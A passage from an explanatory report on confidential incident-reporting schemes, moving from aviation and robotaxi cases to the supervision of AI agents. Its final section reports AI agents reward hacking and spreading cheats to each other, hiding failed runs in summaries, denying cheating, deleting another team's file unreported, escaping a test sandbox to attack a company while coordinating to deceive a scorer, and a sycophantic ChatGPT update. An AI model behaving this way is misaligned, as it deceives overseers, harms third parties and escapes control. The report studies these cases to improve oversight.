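Now suppose the second and third supervisors saw nothing themselves and were repeating what the first had told them. They would have written the same thing whether or not the fault was real, so their reports add no evidence and the chance that it was real stays at 25 percent.

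Many cases fall in between. The second and third supervisors may each have seen a car behave oddly near roadworks, but recognised it as a fault only because a colleague had described one. If each of their reports has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the odds become 6.75 to 9, a probability of 43 percent.

Analysts can look for signs of copying, such as the same unusual phrase or mistake in several reports. It is simpler to ask reporters whether they had heard of the problem before they saw it. The scheme should also record the dates of its own warnings, because they may prompt later reports.

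People who have never spoken to each other can still share a source of error. If the console draws every car half a metre too close to the kerb, all 24 supervisors may report that the cars drive too close to the kerb. Their agreement shows that the display is consistent, but only a measurement in the street could show where the cars are. A log made from the same faulty position data would match the supervisors' reports because it would contain the same error.

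Merging reports of one event, as ASRS does, prevents another kind of double counting. Two people who saw the same car stop on the tracks are good evidence that it stopped, but not that such stops are common. Reports of separate events are better evidence of a pattern. Hooey reproduces an alert about crop-spraying drones that cites three agricultural pilots, who each reported a separate near collision. One of them hit the ground with a wingtip while avoiding a drone.

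### Using language models to sort reports

Staff at a large scheme may want a language model to read reports before they do. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that models can help sort reports but handle doubtful cases badly. Developers have since released stronger models, so current error rates are probably lower than the ones below.

*PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 15 models could decide whether Minnesota's rules required a hospital to report an event, using 5,074 invented cases. Two safety experts reviewed a sample of 90 cases and agreed with the answer key on 87. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right in 95 percent of all cases. In some cases the rules were unclear, and the right answer was to pass the event to a person. GPT-5.5 did best on these, getting 66.5 percent right, and wrongly called most of the rest reportable. The older GPT-5 got only 8 percent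 of them right, although it was right in 90 percent of cases overall.

Other cases left out a fact needed for the decision, which the model could ask for. GPT-5.5 asked nothing in 16 percent of these cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 9 percent. Three models with special medical training almost never asked. In a reporting scheme, failing to ask would be like skipping a callback that the report needed.

Models also tend to exaggerate urgency. *Prompting the Priorities* (2025) tested several models on ranking software security flaws, and every model overestimated severity more often than it underestimated it. Overestimating is the safer error, but it could fill the urgent queue with ordinary reports.

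Coding human factors seems harder. In *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2025) gave models 100 accounts of private-flying accidents and asked which of ten kinds of error or condition had contributed. GPT-5-mini chose exactly the right set for 7 percent of the accidents, Gemini 2.5 Flash for 12 percent, and a much smaller model that the researchers trained for the task for 18 percent. An exact match is a strict test, and GPT-5-mini found at least one correct factor in 88 percent of the accidents. But only 36 percent of the factors it chose were correct, so a count of "complacency" or "poor training" based on its coding would be much too high.

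Matching reports of the same event looks more promising. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) used a small text-matching model to link reports to events in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harm and near harm involving AI. The right event was among the model's first three suggestions 98 percent of the time, or 95 percent in a test that added training reports in date order. When the model had only the titles, the figure fell to 77 percent. Many of the reports are news stories full of names and places, so matching de-identified accounts would probably be harder. Every report in the test belonged to an event already in the database. A model used this way will suggest an old event even for a new fault, and if an analyst accepts the suggestion, the first report of that fault could be missed.

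The risk of invented statements is greatest when a model explains causes. Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, asked four models to analyse 19 published incidents from a confidential radiotherapy scheme. Medical physicists judged that 92 percent of the causes named by Gemini 2.5 Pro were correct, including some that the official analysis had left out. But they also found invented, irrelevant or inaccurate statements in 11 to 61 percent of the analyses, depending on the model. If a scheme kept such an analysis but destroyed the original report, nobody could later find the mistakes.

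For now, models are best used to suggest which reports analysts should read first and which might describe the same event. They can also draft questions for the callback, since an unnecessary question does little harm. People should still read every report before the scheme destroys it. A small scheme can manage that easily, because reading 200 reports a month at ten minutes each takes about 33 hours.

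A scheme too large for that should at least check a random sample of the reports that the model ranked low. The sample has to be big, because even if analysts read 100 of them and find nothing urgent, up to about 3 percent of the rest could still be urgent, or as many as 30 in 1,000.

The scheme must also control where the text goes, because sending a report to an outside company's model shares the reporter's account with another organisation. When Wang and colleagues tested two incidents from their own hospital, they first removed the identifying details, then used a service that was legally barred from training on the data. A reporting scheme would need to do the same, or run a model on its own computers if it wants to match reports before removing exact times and places.

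## Turning reports into design changes

Once a scheme has checked a report, someone still has to decide what to change. In the 1940s, Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, psychologists at an American military laboratory, collected pilots' accounts of their errors and looked for mistakes that a better cockpit would prevent. They gathered 460 accounts of errors in using aircraft controls and 270 of errors in reading instruments.

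### What pilots' errors revealed about cockpits

Fitts and Jones gathered accounts of the 270 instrument errors for *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947) through interviews and printed forms. They interviewed 50 pilots individually and 50 more in groups, and received 524 forms, of which 187 described an instrument error. Pilots could describe their own mistake or one they had watched someone else make. All the accounts were anonymous, and they were sorted into nine kinds.

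| Kind of error | Accounts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading a dial with several pointers, or a pointer and a number window | 48 | Reading the altimeter wrongly by 1,000 feet |
| Reversing an indication | 47 | Trying to level the wings and banking further |
| Misunderstanding a signal | 37 | Confusing the fuel and heater warning lights |
| Being unable to see a dial clearly | 37 | Worn markings or frost on the glass |
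| Mistaking one instrument for another | 36 | Confusing the engine-speed and pressure gauges |
| Trusting an instrument that had failed | 25 | Following a broken artificial horizon |
| Misreading a scale | 15 | Misjudging a value between two numbers |
| Believing a bodily sensation over the instruments | 14 | Misjudging the aircraft's attitude in cloud |
| Forgetting to check an instrument | 11 | Not looking at the fuel gauge before take-off |

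The most common single mistake was misreading the altimeter by exactly 1,000 feet, which 36 pilots described. The altimeter had three pointers on one small dial, and pilots who misread it usually thought they were higher than they were. One B-29 pilot practising night landings flew 1,000 feet too low, hit a field short of the runway, bounced and landed safely. When so many people misread the same dial in the same way, the dial's design is a more likely cause than the people. The pilots who made errors were not all beginners, since the pilot in command made at least 125 of the 270 errors.

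Fitts and Jones assumed that many "pilot errors" came from design, and they asked only about errors. Their counts therefore can't show how much design mattered compared with, say, tiredness. They also noticed that fewer forms contained a usable account of an instrument error than of a control error. Pilots may have made fewer instrument errors or often failed to notice them.

Fitts and Jones suggested several replacements for the altimeter, including separate dials with one pointer each, a moving tape behind a window, and a single pointer with a counter. They used the reports to identify the problem but left the choice of a solution to experiments. Their colleague Walter Grether was already testing how well people could read alternative dials. Fitts and Jones also asked three engineering laboratories to review ten suggestions, with each laboratory covering the instruments it was responsible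 for.

The best-known redesign of the period came from slightly earlier work by Alphonse Chapanis. Pilots were confusing two controls that looked alike and sat close together. According to UX Magazine's *Pilot error Chapanis and the shape of things to come*, manufacturers could not move the controls apart on existing aircraft, so Chapanis gave them different shapes. Pilots could then tell them apart by touch. The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today’s Planes Safer* (2022) notes that aircraft still have such controls.

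Designers of other machines can reuse some of this work. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) reports what people said when asked similar questions about driving cars and using computers. The categories for control errors fitted cars and computers better than the categories for instrument errors. The designer of a robotaxi console could therefore start from the old list of control errors, but would probably need new categories for what supervisors misread on the screen.

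### How far an ASRS alert reaches

Fitts and Jones worked for the air force that bought the aircraft. ASRS has much less influence over manufacturers, and NASA acknowledges that it has no authority to correct a problem itself. It notifies the responsible organisation of urgent hazards through alert bulletins and of less urgent ones through "For Your Information" notices. It also discusses some hazards in a monthly call with the FAA and others.

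According to NASA's CALLBACK, ASRS received 8,846 reports and sent 36 alerts in February 2026. Five of the alerts concerned aircraft or their equipment. From 2014 to 2023, ASRS received about 928,000 reports and sent 1,556 alerts, or roughly one alert for every 600 reports. Some reports described the same events, and some described slips that no alert could fix. Reports that don't lead to an alert can still be useful, because NASA also uses reports in its newsletter, database and research.

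Of those 1,556 alerts, 357 (23 percent) concerned aircraft systems, avionics or engines, and 389 concerned the condition and maintenance of airport facilities. One airport alert in 2023 was about taxiway markings at Los Angeles. The airport replied that the markings met the standards but could be hard to make out in bad weather. It promised to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge so that nobody would mistake the area for one in use.

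By contrast, when Charlotte's airport replied to an alert about ramp procedures, it concluded that a controller had given a crew the wrong instructions and said it was working with controllers to make sure they gave correct ones. That may have been the right answer, but the airport did not explain in its reply why the wrong instruction was easy to give.

Over the same ten years, ASRS staff recorded one request from an aircraft manufacturer to search the database, compared with 58 from the FAA and 12 from the media. This is weak evidence that manufacturers ignore the reports, because they can search the public database themselves and NASA's totals for online searches don't show who did the searching. Still, a scheme for autonomous systems should send its findings to a particular person at the manufacturer rather than wait for someone there to look.

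NASA says ASRS contributed to several larger changes, including a 1981 rule that limits what crews may do and discuss at critical stages of flight, and played an early part in developing collision-warning equipment. Many organisations worked on such changes, so it is hard to say how much the reports contributed. NASA also says it is impossible to know how many accidents ASRS has prevented.

### What automation surprises tell a designer

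Designers can learn more from the reports themselves than from the alerts. An *automation surprise* happens when an automated system does something its operator did not expect. *Understanding Automation Surprise* (Trippe and Mauro, 2015) examined 558 ASRS reports from 2012 in which airline crews mentioned automation, and found surprises in 234. In 149 of these, the aircraft's speed, height or course had changed substantially without the crew noticing. A controller noticed before the pilots in 63 percent of the cases where an aircraft strayed off course.

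Trippe and Mauro could identify what led to the surprise in 213 cases. In 140 of them, or 66 percent, it was the pilots' own actions. But in 73 of those 140 cases, the pilots were trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control, and in another 20 percent of the 140 they were dealing with an equipment problem. Only about 39 cases, or 18 percent of the 213, began with a pilot's mistake that nothing outside had prompted. A manager who read only the 66 percent figure might order more training and overlook the instructions and equipment problems that prompted most of the pilots' actions.

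In a typical case, a controller changes the route and a pilot enters it incorrectly. The pilot discovers the mistake when the aircraft follows the entry and turns the wrong way. More than half of the surprises came during arrival and approach, when controllers give many such instructions, and only 13 percent came during cruise.

Trippe and Mauro recommend changes in three areas:

- *Displays* should show the path that the automation will fly, so that a pilot can spot a wrong entry before the aircraft acts on it.
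- *Training* should cover what each mode controls, where it gets its data and targets, and what it does when it reaches a target.
- *Air traffic control* should change its arrival and approach procedures so that crews face fewer unnecessary surprises.

The advice on displays would suit a robotaxi console. Before a remote assistant approves a path around a parked van, the screen could show where the car will stop afterwards and any tram tracks there.

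Of the 200 cases where Trippe and Mauro could tell how pilots responded to a surprise, pilots took manual control in 90 and used some form of automation to recover in 110. Designers should therefore offer operators an option between full automation and full manual control, such as a simple command to hold the current height and heading.

The 66 percent figure may exaggerate the pilots' role. Pilots usually know when they have typed the wrong number, but they rarely reported what mechanics found after a suspected equipment fault. Analysts could therefore confirm pilot error more easily than an equipment fault.

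In *Aircraft automation and human performance*, a TU Wien dissertation, Hörhager (2025) examined 496 pilot reports to ASRS from 2017 to 2024. The reports described breaches of height and airspace limits, unstable approaches, mistakes in programming the flight computer and warnings that the aircraft was too close to the ground, as well as distraction, dependence on automation and loss of flying skill. Several of these problems resemble those from 2012 and so seem to have persisted. But the two studies selected their reports differently, so we can't tell from them whether surprises became more or less common.

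### Twelve reports of a drone that turned back

Suppose a company delivers parcels by drone to a village on the far side of a hill. In six weeks, its reporting scheme receives twelve reports of a drone turning for home, apparently without a command, before delivering its parcel.

The analyst first checks whether the reports describe the same problem. Two of them concern the same flight, which leaves eleven flights. On one, the console's log shows that the pilot pressed "return" instead of "resume", the button beside it. On two others, the drone turned back correctly because its battery was low. On the remaining eight, the drone lost its radio link behind the hill for more than three seconds, which triggers an automatic return. The analyst opens a separate file for the button error, since other pilots could easily make it too, and keeps the eight flights together.

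These eight reports are already matched to a log, the second-highest level of support described earlier. The analyst asks the company to search all its logs to find out how common the problem is. Of the 2,400 flights to the village in those six weeks, 40 (one in 60) turned back after losing the link, and the pilots had reported a fifth of those.

The analyst then writes a *hazard statement*, which sets out the conditions, what the machine does and what harm could follow:

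> After three seconds without a radio link, the drone flies straight home at a height of 60 metres. On the village route, this takes it over a 55-metre crane, which it could hit in a strong downdraught.

The statement does not blame anyone or propose a remedy. Readers would have thought of training straight away if the analyst had written "pilots are confused by return-to-home", and of an alarm if the analyst had written "no alarm when the link drops".

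The hazard now needs an owner, one named person with the authority to fix it. In this case, that is the head of flight software. A safety manager who can only forward the statement would be a poor choice, as would a committee whose members could each expect someone else to act. The owner has two weeks to reply and must give written reasons for refusing a change.

There are four kinds of remedy to compare.

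| Remedy | What the company could do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Change the behaviour | Make the drone wait ten seconds before turning back, then retrace its outward route | If the link is really gone, the drone flies about 100 metres further before turning, and its way home is longer |
| Change the interface | Tell the pilot why the drone turned back and which way it will go | The pilot can't send a command while the link is down |
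| Change the operating limits | Send drones around the hill | Every flight takes longer and uses more battery |
| Train the pilots | Teach them to expect drones to turn back behind the hill | The drone still flies over the crane |

The company can combine these fixes. It can send drones around the hill from that afternoon, because this needs no new software, and start work on changing the drone's behaviour. It can also add an explanation to the screen so that pilots don't have to guess what happened, though this won't keep the drone away from the crane. With an AI agent, changing the behaviour might mean training the model on users' feedback, which has its own problems.

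Before releasing the new software, the engineers replay the 40 flights that turned back. In 36 of them the link returned within ten seconds, so only four drones would have turned back under the new rule. The engineers then cut the link over empty land for five, nine, eleven and 60 seconds. They repeat the test in a headwind with a low battery, because the way home is now three kilometres instead of two and a drone that used to get back safely might run out of power. They find that the drone must start for home with more charge than before, and they change that setting too.

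The scheme then replies to the people who reported. Because it may no longer have their names, it sends every pilot a short note on what was reported, how often the problem appeared in the logs and what the company changed. The note should also mention the two low-battery flights. The drones behaved as designed, but their pilots were surprised, so the company should ask whether the battery warning was clear. Without such a note, pilots may conclude that their reports vanish, as some British drone users complained to the CAA.

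After the company restores the direct route, it checks the next 2,400 flights. If the replay was right, about four drones should turn back. The company should count the turn-backs in the logs, since pilots may report fewer as they get used to them. If the true average is four, the chance of seeing ten or more is below 1 percent, so the owner should reopen the case if the count reaches ten. The analyst also looks for new kinds of complaint, since a drone that flies on for ten seconds without a link may surprise people in a different way.

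### The warning at Uber

On 13 March 2018, Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing operations of Uber's self-driving unit, emailed a warning to the unit's head, its vice-president of software and five other executives and lawyers. Five days later, the crash described earlier killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* made the email public that December.

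Miller wrote that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February", usually because of poor behaviour by the operator or the technology. He also thought several backup drivers had not been properly vetted or trained (Corbett, 2018, *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*). He complained that the cars should not be hitting things every 15,000 miles, a figure also reported in *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018). According to Gizmodo, he described a car that had driven along a pavement for several metres, and said the incident was "essentially ignored" until he raised it.

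The executives reportedly did not reply to Miller, who was about to leave for another job. His superior told him the team would look into the matter. Uber discussed his concerns in an internal safety review, but only after Herzberg's death.

How often the cars crashed is unclear. Uber's records, which the NTSB examined, list 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. Miller's description implies about 14 damaged cars in February alone, but he may have included minor scrapes and cars being driven manually.

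The published extracts from Miller's email describe a pattern of poor safety, but not the particular faults that contributed to Herzberg's death. Even if engineers had started work on the email the next morning, they might not have found those faults before the crash five days after it was sent. Suspending the tests would have prevented the crash. Miller said he would have expected Waymo, his former employer, to consider grounding its whole fleet if a car drove on a pavement.

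A review might have found the problems that the NTSB's investigation identified. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. It also could not allow for pedestrians crossing the road away from a marked crossing.

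Uber's operators told investigators that they regularly encountered people crossing away from marked crossings, and the company's training course prepared them for it. The test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators could use a tablet to mark occasions when the car behaved oddly. Uber therefore had both the knowledge and a way to collect reports, but its software still did not assume that pedestrians might cross away from marked crossings.

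Uber also left the operator with little protection against a lapse in attention:

- *Emergency braking*: Uber had disabled Volvo's automatic braking partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of Herzberg's movement.
- *A second person*: about five months before the crash, Uber went from two operators in each car to one, who had to watch the road and also record unusual events.
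- *Supervision*: each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video.
- *Safety management*: the unit had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations did that job as well, without experience in safety management.

The NTSB concluded that the operator had been looking at a video on her phone, a finding her lawyers later disputed. It named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. Uber already had evidence that the problem lay in the job as well as in the people doing it. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, and had dismissed nine and retrained nine.

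Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018 with two operators in each car and a camera system that alerted them and their supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also set up a safety department and let any employee raise a concern and ask for testing to stop. Engineers changed the radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on. They also changed the software to keep an object's movement history when it reclassified the object, and to account for people crossing anywhere. In Uber's own simulation, the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact and avoided the crash. These changes were technically possible within nine months of the crash, and perhaps before it.

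### What makers must do once a system is in use

Uber was testing an unfinished system, and Arizona did not require it to submit a safety plan. Makers of finished products have more duties. Under American law, a vehicle manufacturer that decides one of its models has a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days and offer owners a remedy. Larger manufacturers also regularly send NHTSA figures on complaints, injury claims and warranty repairs. Holders of FAA design approvals for aircraft must report certain failures and defects, but most small drones fly without such an approval, so that rule does not cover their makers.

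UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed while the driver does something else. In countries that apply it, the manufacturer must actively monitor safety-related incidents after the cars go on sale, deal with weaknesses it finds and report critical incidents to the authority that approved the system.

A broader regulation would extend such duties to automated driving in general. A UN working party approved a draft in January 2026, and the forum that adopts vehicle regulations was due to vote on it in June. The draft would require manufacturers to run a safety management system, present evidence that the vehicle is safe, and monitor and report its performance in use. Countries normally have six months to object after a regulation is adopted, so even a successful vote in June would not have made it binding before about the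 start of 2027. In late 2026, manufacturers therefore still work under Regulation 157 and national rules. The United States does not belong to the agreement behind Regulation 157 and lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

Operators' reports can help a manufacturer meet these duties, particularly when the machine's sensors miss a problem. But the American duty to report a defect begins only once the manufacturer has decided that there is one, and it does not require the manufacturer to ask remote assistants what they have seen or to reply to them. A reporting scheme can send the manufacturer a dated hazard statement, which makes it harder for the manufacturer to claim later that it did not know about the hazard.

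### Remedies that miss the hazard

Even a company that takes reports seriously can choose the wrong remedy, for instance by fixing the problem with the most dramatic story. A pilot in Fitts and Jones's study described a student whose P-38 fighter had lost its generator. The student misread the engine-speed dial and set the propellers about 1,000 revolutions per minute too low. When he had to abandon a landing, the aircraft could not regain speed, and he ditched in the water. A designer who remembered that story might have started with the engine-speed dial, but at most eight of the 270 accounts involved that mistake, while 36 involved misreading the altimeter by 1,000 feet, which could also kill a crew.

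A rare fault can still deserve attention first if it is likely to kill someone. Before discussing individual stories, the owner should estimate how often each hazard occurs and how much harm it could do. In the drone example, the flight over the crane is the most alarming detail, but moving that one route would leave drones on every other route flying straight home over whatever lay below.

Adding an alarm is often cheap and lets a company show that it did something. But the pilots Fitts and Jones studied had already missed warning lights and horns, or confused one warning with another. Suppose the drone company sounded an alarm whenever a link dropped for one second, and this happened 600 times in six weeks. Pilots would hear 15 alarms for each of the 40 drones that turned back. They could do nothing about any of these alarms while the link was down, and would soon stop listening to them.

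Designers can also go too far in avoiding false alarms. Uber was worried about false alarms, so its software held back hard braking for one second after it recognised an emergency, and gave the operator no warning during that second. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. Before adding an alarm, a designer should be able to say what the operator is supposed to do when it sounds, and check in a simulator that the operator has time to do it.

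Training is the easiest remedy to overuse, because nobody has to redesign anything. It works well when operators lack a fact they could act on. A sentence about automatic descent might have saved the drone that came down in a tree on a low battery. Training does much less for lapses of attention, as the experiments on automation complacency showed, and it can't repair a fault in the software. Uber taught its operators to expect people to cross the road outside marked crossings, but its cars still could not predict that anyone would do so.

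If several trained operators make the same mistake with the same machine, the owner should first look for a cause in the machine's design. An owner who still chooses more training over a design change should write down why the machine can't be changed and how many repeats of the mistake would lead them to reconsider.

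## Running a scheme for people who supervise AI agents

The drone company in the last example could rewrite its own software, but a company that uses AI agents often can't change the model inside them because another company trained it. The people who run its reporting scheme therefore have to protect the company's work from a fault in the model right away, then persuade the model's developer to remove the fault.

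Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, define an *AI agent* as a system that needs fairly little human help to plan a task, work through its steps, operate tools and act on its surroundings. Its operator may be an employee who asks it to fix a bug, a developer who builds it into a product, or a customer who lets it book a trip. None of them needs a licence, and few would think of themselves as operators.

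### How agents differ from vehicles

An agent can leave a fuller record than a car does, because its transcript may contain every instruction, command and result. But an engineer who delegates 15 tasks a day and needs 20 minutes to read each transcript would spend five hours a day reading. Most people will read the agent's closing summary instead, so evidence of a fault can go unseen in storage for months.

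Thousands of companies may also use the same model. A fault that one engineer notices probably affects all of them, and one change by the developer can remove it everywhere. The same is true of cars that share software, but agents can also pick up bad habits from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on *reward hacking*, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94 percent of those that saw an accepted cheat also cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". A company should therefore store its incident reports where its agents can't read them.

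Transcripts are harder to de-identify than a pilot's report form. They can contain passwords, customer records and colleagues' messages, and the reporter's username may appear in every file path. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that monitoring individual queries raises more serious privacy problems than monitoring model training, because it directly affects the people using the model.

Unlike a car, the agent also writes an account of its own work, and that account may mislead. Suppose an agent runs an experiment ten times, gets a good result once and mentions only that result in its summary. Someone who read only the summary would think the method worked reliably, although the transcript would show nine failures.

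Asking the agent directly may not help. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all the institute's tests of what models can do. According to CyberScoop, the models failed to acknowledge the cheating, and fewer than half called it wrong when a user challenged them. In *METR's Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by a group that evaluates AI models, 25 of 44 cases involved both overstepping the task and some element of deception. METR included only cases where agents clearly acted against the user's intention, so these figures don't show how often agents deceive people.

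An operator should first write down what they saw, then put the agent's explanation in a separate box. That explanation is new text the model produced after the event, and an analyst can check it against the recorded commands.

### What cheating rates in tests can tell an operator

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its safety tests that gives the share of runs in which agents cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds figures of 4.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file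 that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

These rates don't carry over to ordinary use, because a scenario has to contain a tempting shortcut to measure cheating, and many everyday tasks have none. Suppose one task in 50 at a company offers such a shortcut, and the company's agent takes 8 percent of them. The agent would then cheat on one task in 625, which is still about five a day if it handles 3,000 tasks daily.

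The company's true figure could be far from this, because agents' behaviour depends on the circumstances. In Vaid's experiments, when agents were told that the company would accept anything that passed the visible tests, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. The tracker's estimates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 percent, with a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

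An employer can reasonably choose between models based on a difference as large as 0.8 versus 50.9 percent. To learn how often an agent cheats on the employer's own work, the employer would have to check a sample of that work.

### Where an operator can report in late 2026

Most people will report first to the company that made the agent. ChatGPT users can press thumbs up or thumbs down, and developers often post complaints on public code-hosting sites. Less is known about what happens inside AI companies. The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 review, *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, found no information about a framework at OpenAI for reporting serious incidents. It also describes an agreement among Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement can cover dangers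 that have not yet caused harm, but it applies only between member companies, and its use in practice is unclear.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of the largest models. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, they must report four kinds of *critical safety incident*:

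- unauthorised tampering with a model that causes serious harm
- a catastrophic risk that becomes real
- loss of control of a model that leads to injury or major property damage
- a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards

Only the last of these could be a near miss, because it doesn't depend on anyone coming to harm.

The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Members of the public can also report incidents, through a confidential portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. They must give the date, a short plain description and the reason the event qualifies. Under the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, the office must review developers' reports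 but may choose whether to review the public's. From 2027 it will publish an annual summary without names.

AI safety laws can fail to cover serious incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not apply, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with those passed in New York and Illinois, which also deal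 with incident reporting.

The European Union's AI Act has two sets of incident-reporting rules. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce this in August 2026. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, must report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days, or within 10 days if someone has died and two days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. Most high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of them, in some cases to August 2028, so a company should check which date applies to its system.

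A serious incident under the Act means actual harm, such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights, so near misses don't count. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must report serious incidents to the provider, and anyone can complain to an authority about a breach of the Act. Many coding agents will not be high-risk systems.

Whistleblower laws protect some employees, but they suit reports of wrongdoing better than reports of unexpected agent behavior. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who can use SB 53's protection. It covers employees of the developer whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so it doesn't protect an engineer at a customer's company. EU law protects workers who report breaches of the AI Act, but a company whose agent quietly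 skips half a task has probably not broken any law.

That leaves the public databases. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, compared the two main general ones as of May 2024, when the AI Incident Database held 657 incidents and AIAAIC held 905. Anyone can submit to either, and editors review submissions before publishing them. The AI Incident Database explicitly accepts near harms. But both draw largely on news stories, which rarely cover an agent's minor mistakes in an office.

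A newer collection, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, comes closer to experience reporting. It has 3,607 accounts of misbehaving agents from users' public posts. A language model classified 43 percent as "overeagerness" and 17 percent as destructive actions. Nobody has verified the events, and the collection leaves out people whose employers forbid public posts about their work. Analysts also cannot call the users who posted to speak in confidence.

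| Channel | Near misses | Reports from ordinary operators |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and support forms at AI companies | Yes, if the user notices one | Yes |
| Sharing agreement among AI companies | Some | No |
| SB 53 | Only a model evading safeguards | Yes, but the state need not review them |
| EU AI Act | No | Mainly through the employer or a complaint |
| AI Incident Database | Yes | Yes, usually with a news story |
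| Reward Hacking in the Wild | Yes | Only if they post publicly |

None of these is an equivalent of ASRS for AI agents, with a confidential callback and protection for the reporter. When Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries, fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

A company can still override a warning from skilled operators. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it tended to please users at the expense of good answers. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, is OpenAI's account of what went wrong.

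OpenAI trains a model partly by having it write responses, scoring them with several *reward signals*, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Joanne Jang, then its head of model behaviour, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

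Before the release, expert testers talked to the model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style.

The model did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI considered holding back the update because of a few people's impressions, but chose to launch it.

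The users' approval was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI judged that trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just used in training. If users rate flattery highly, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them and then score well in a trial that uses the same kind of rating. The testers' unease was the only evidence without this bias.

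By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's staff could see that the model was not behaving as they intended. They changed its standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the quantitative results are good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model early and comment on it. It also promised to announce small updates and explain their known limitations. These changes address the right failure, but OpenAI did not say how many testers would have to raise concerns to stop a launch.

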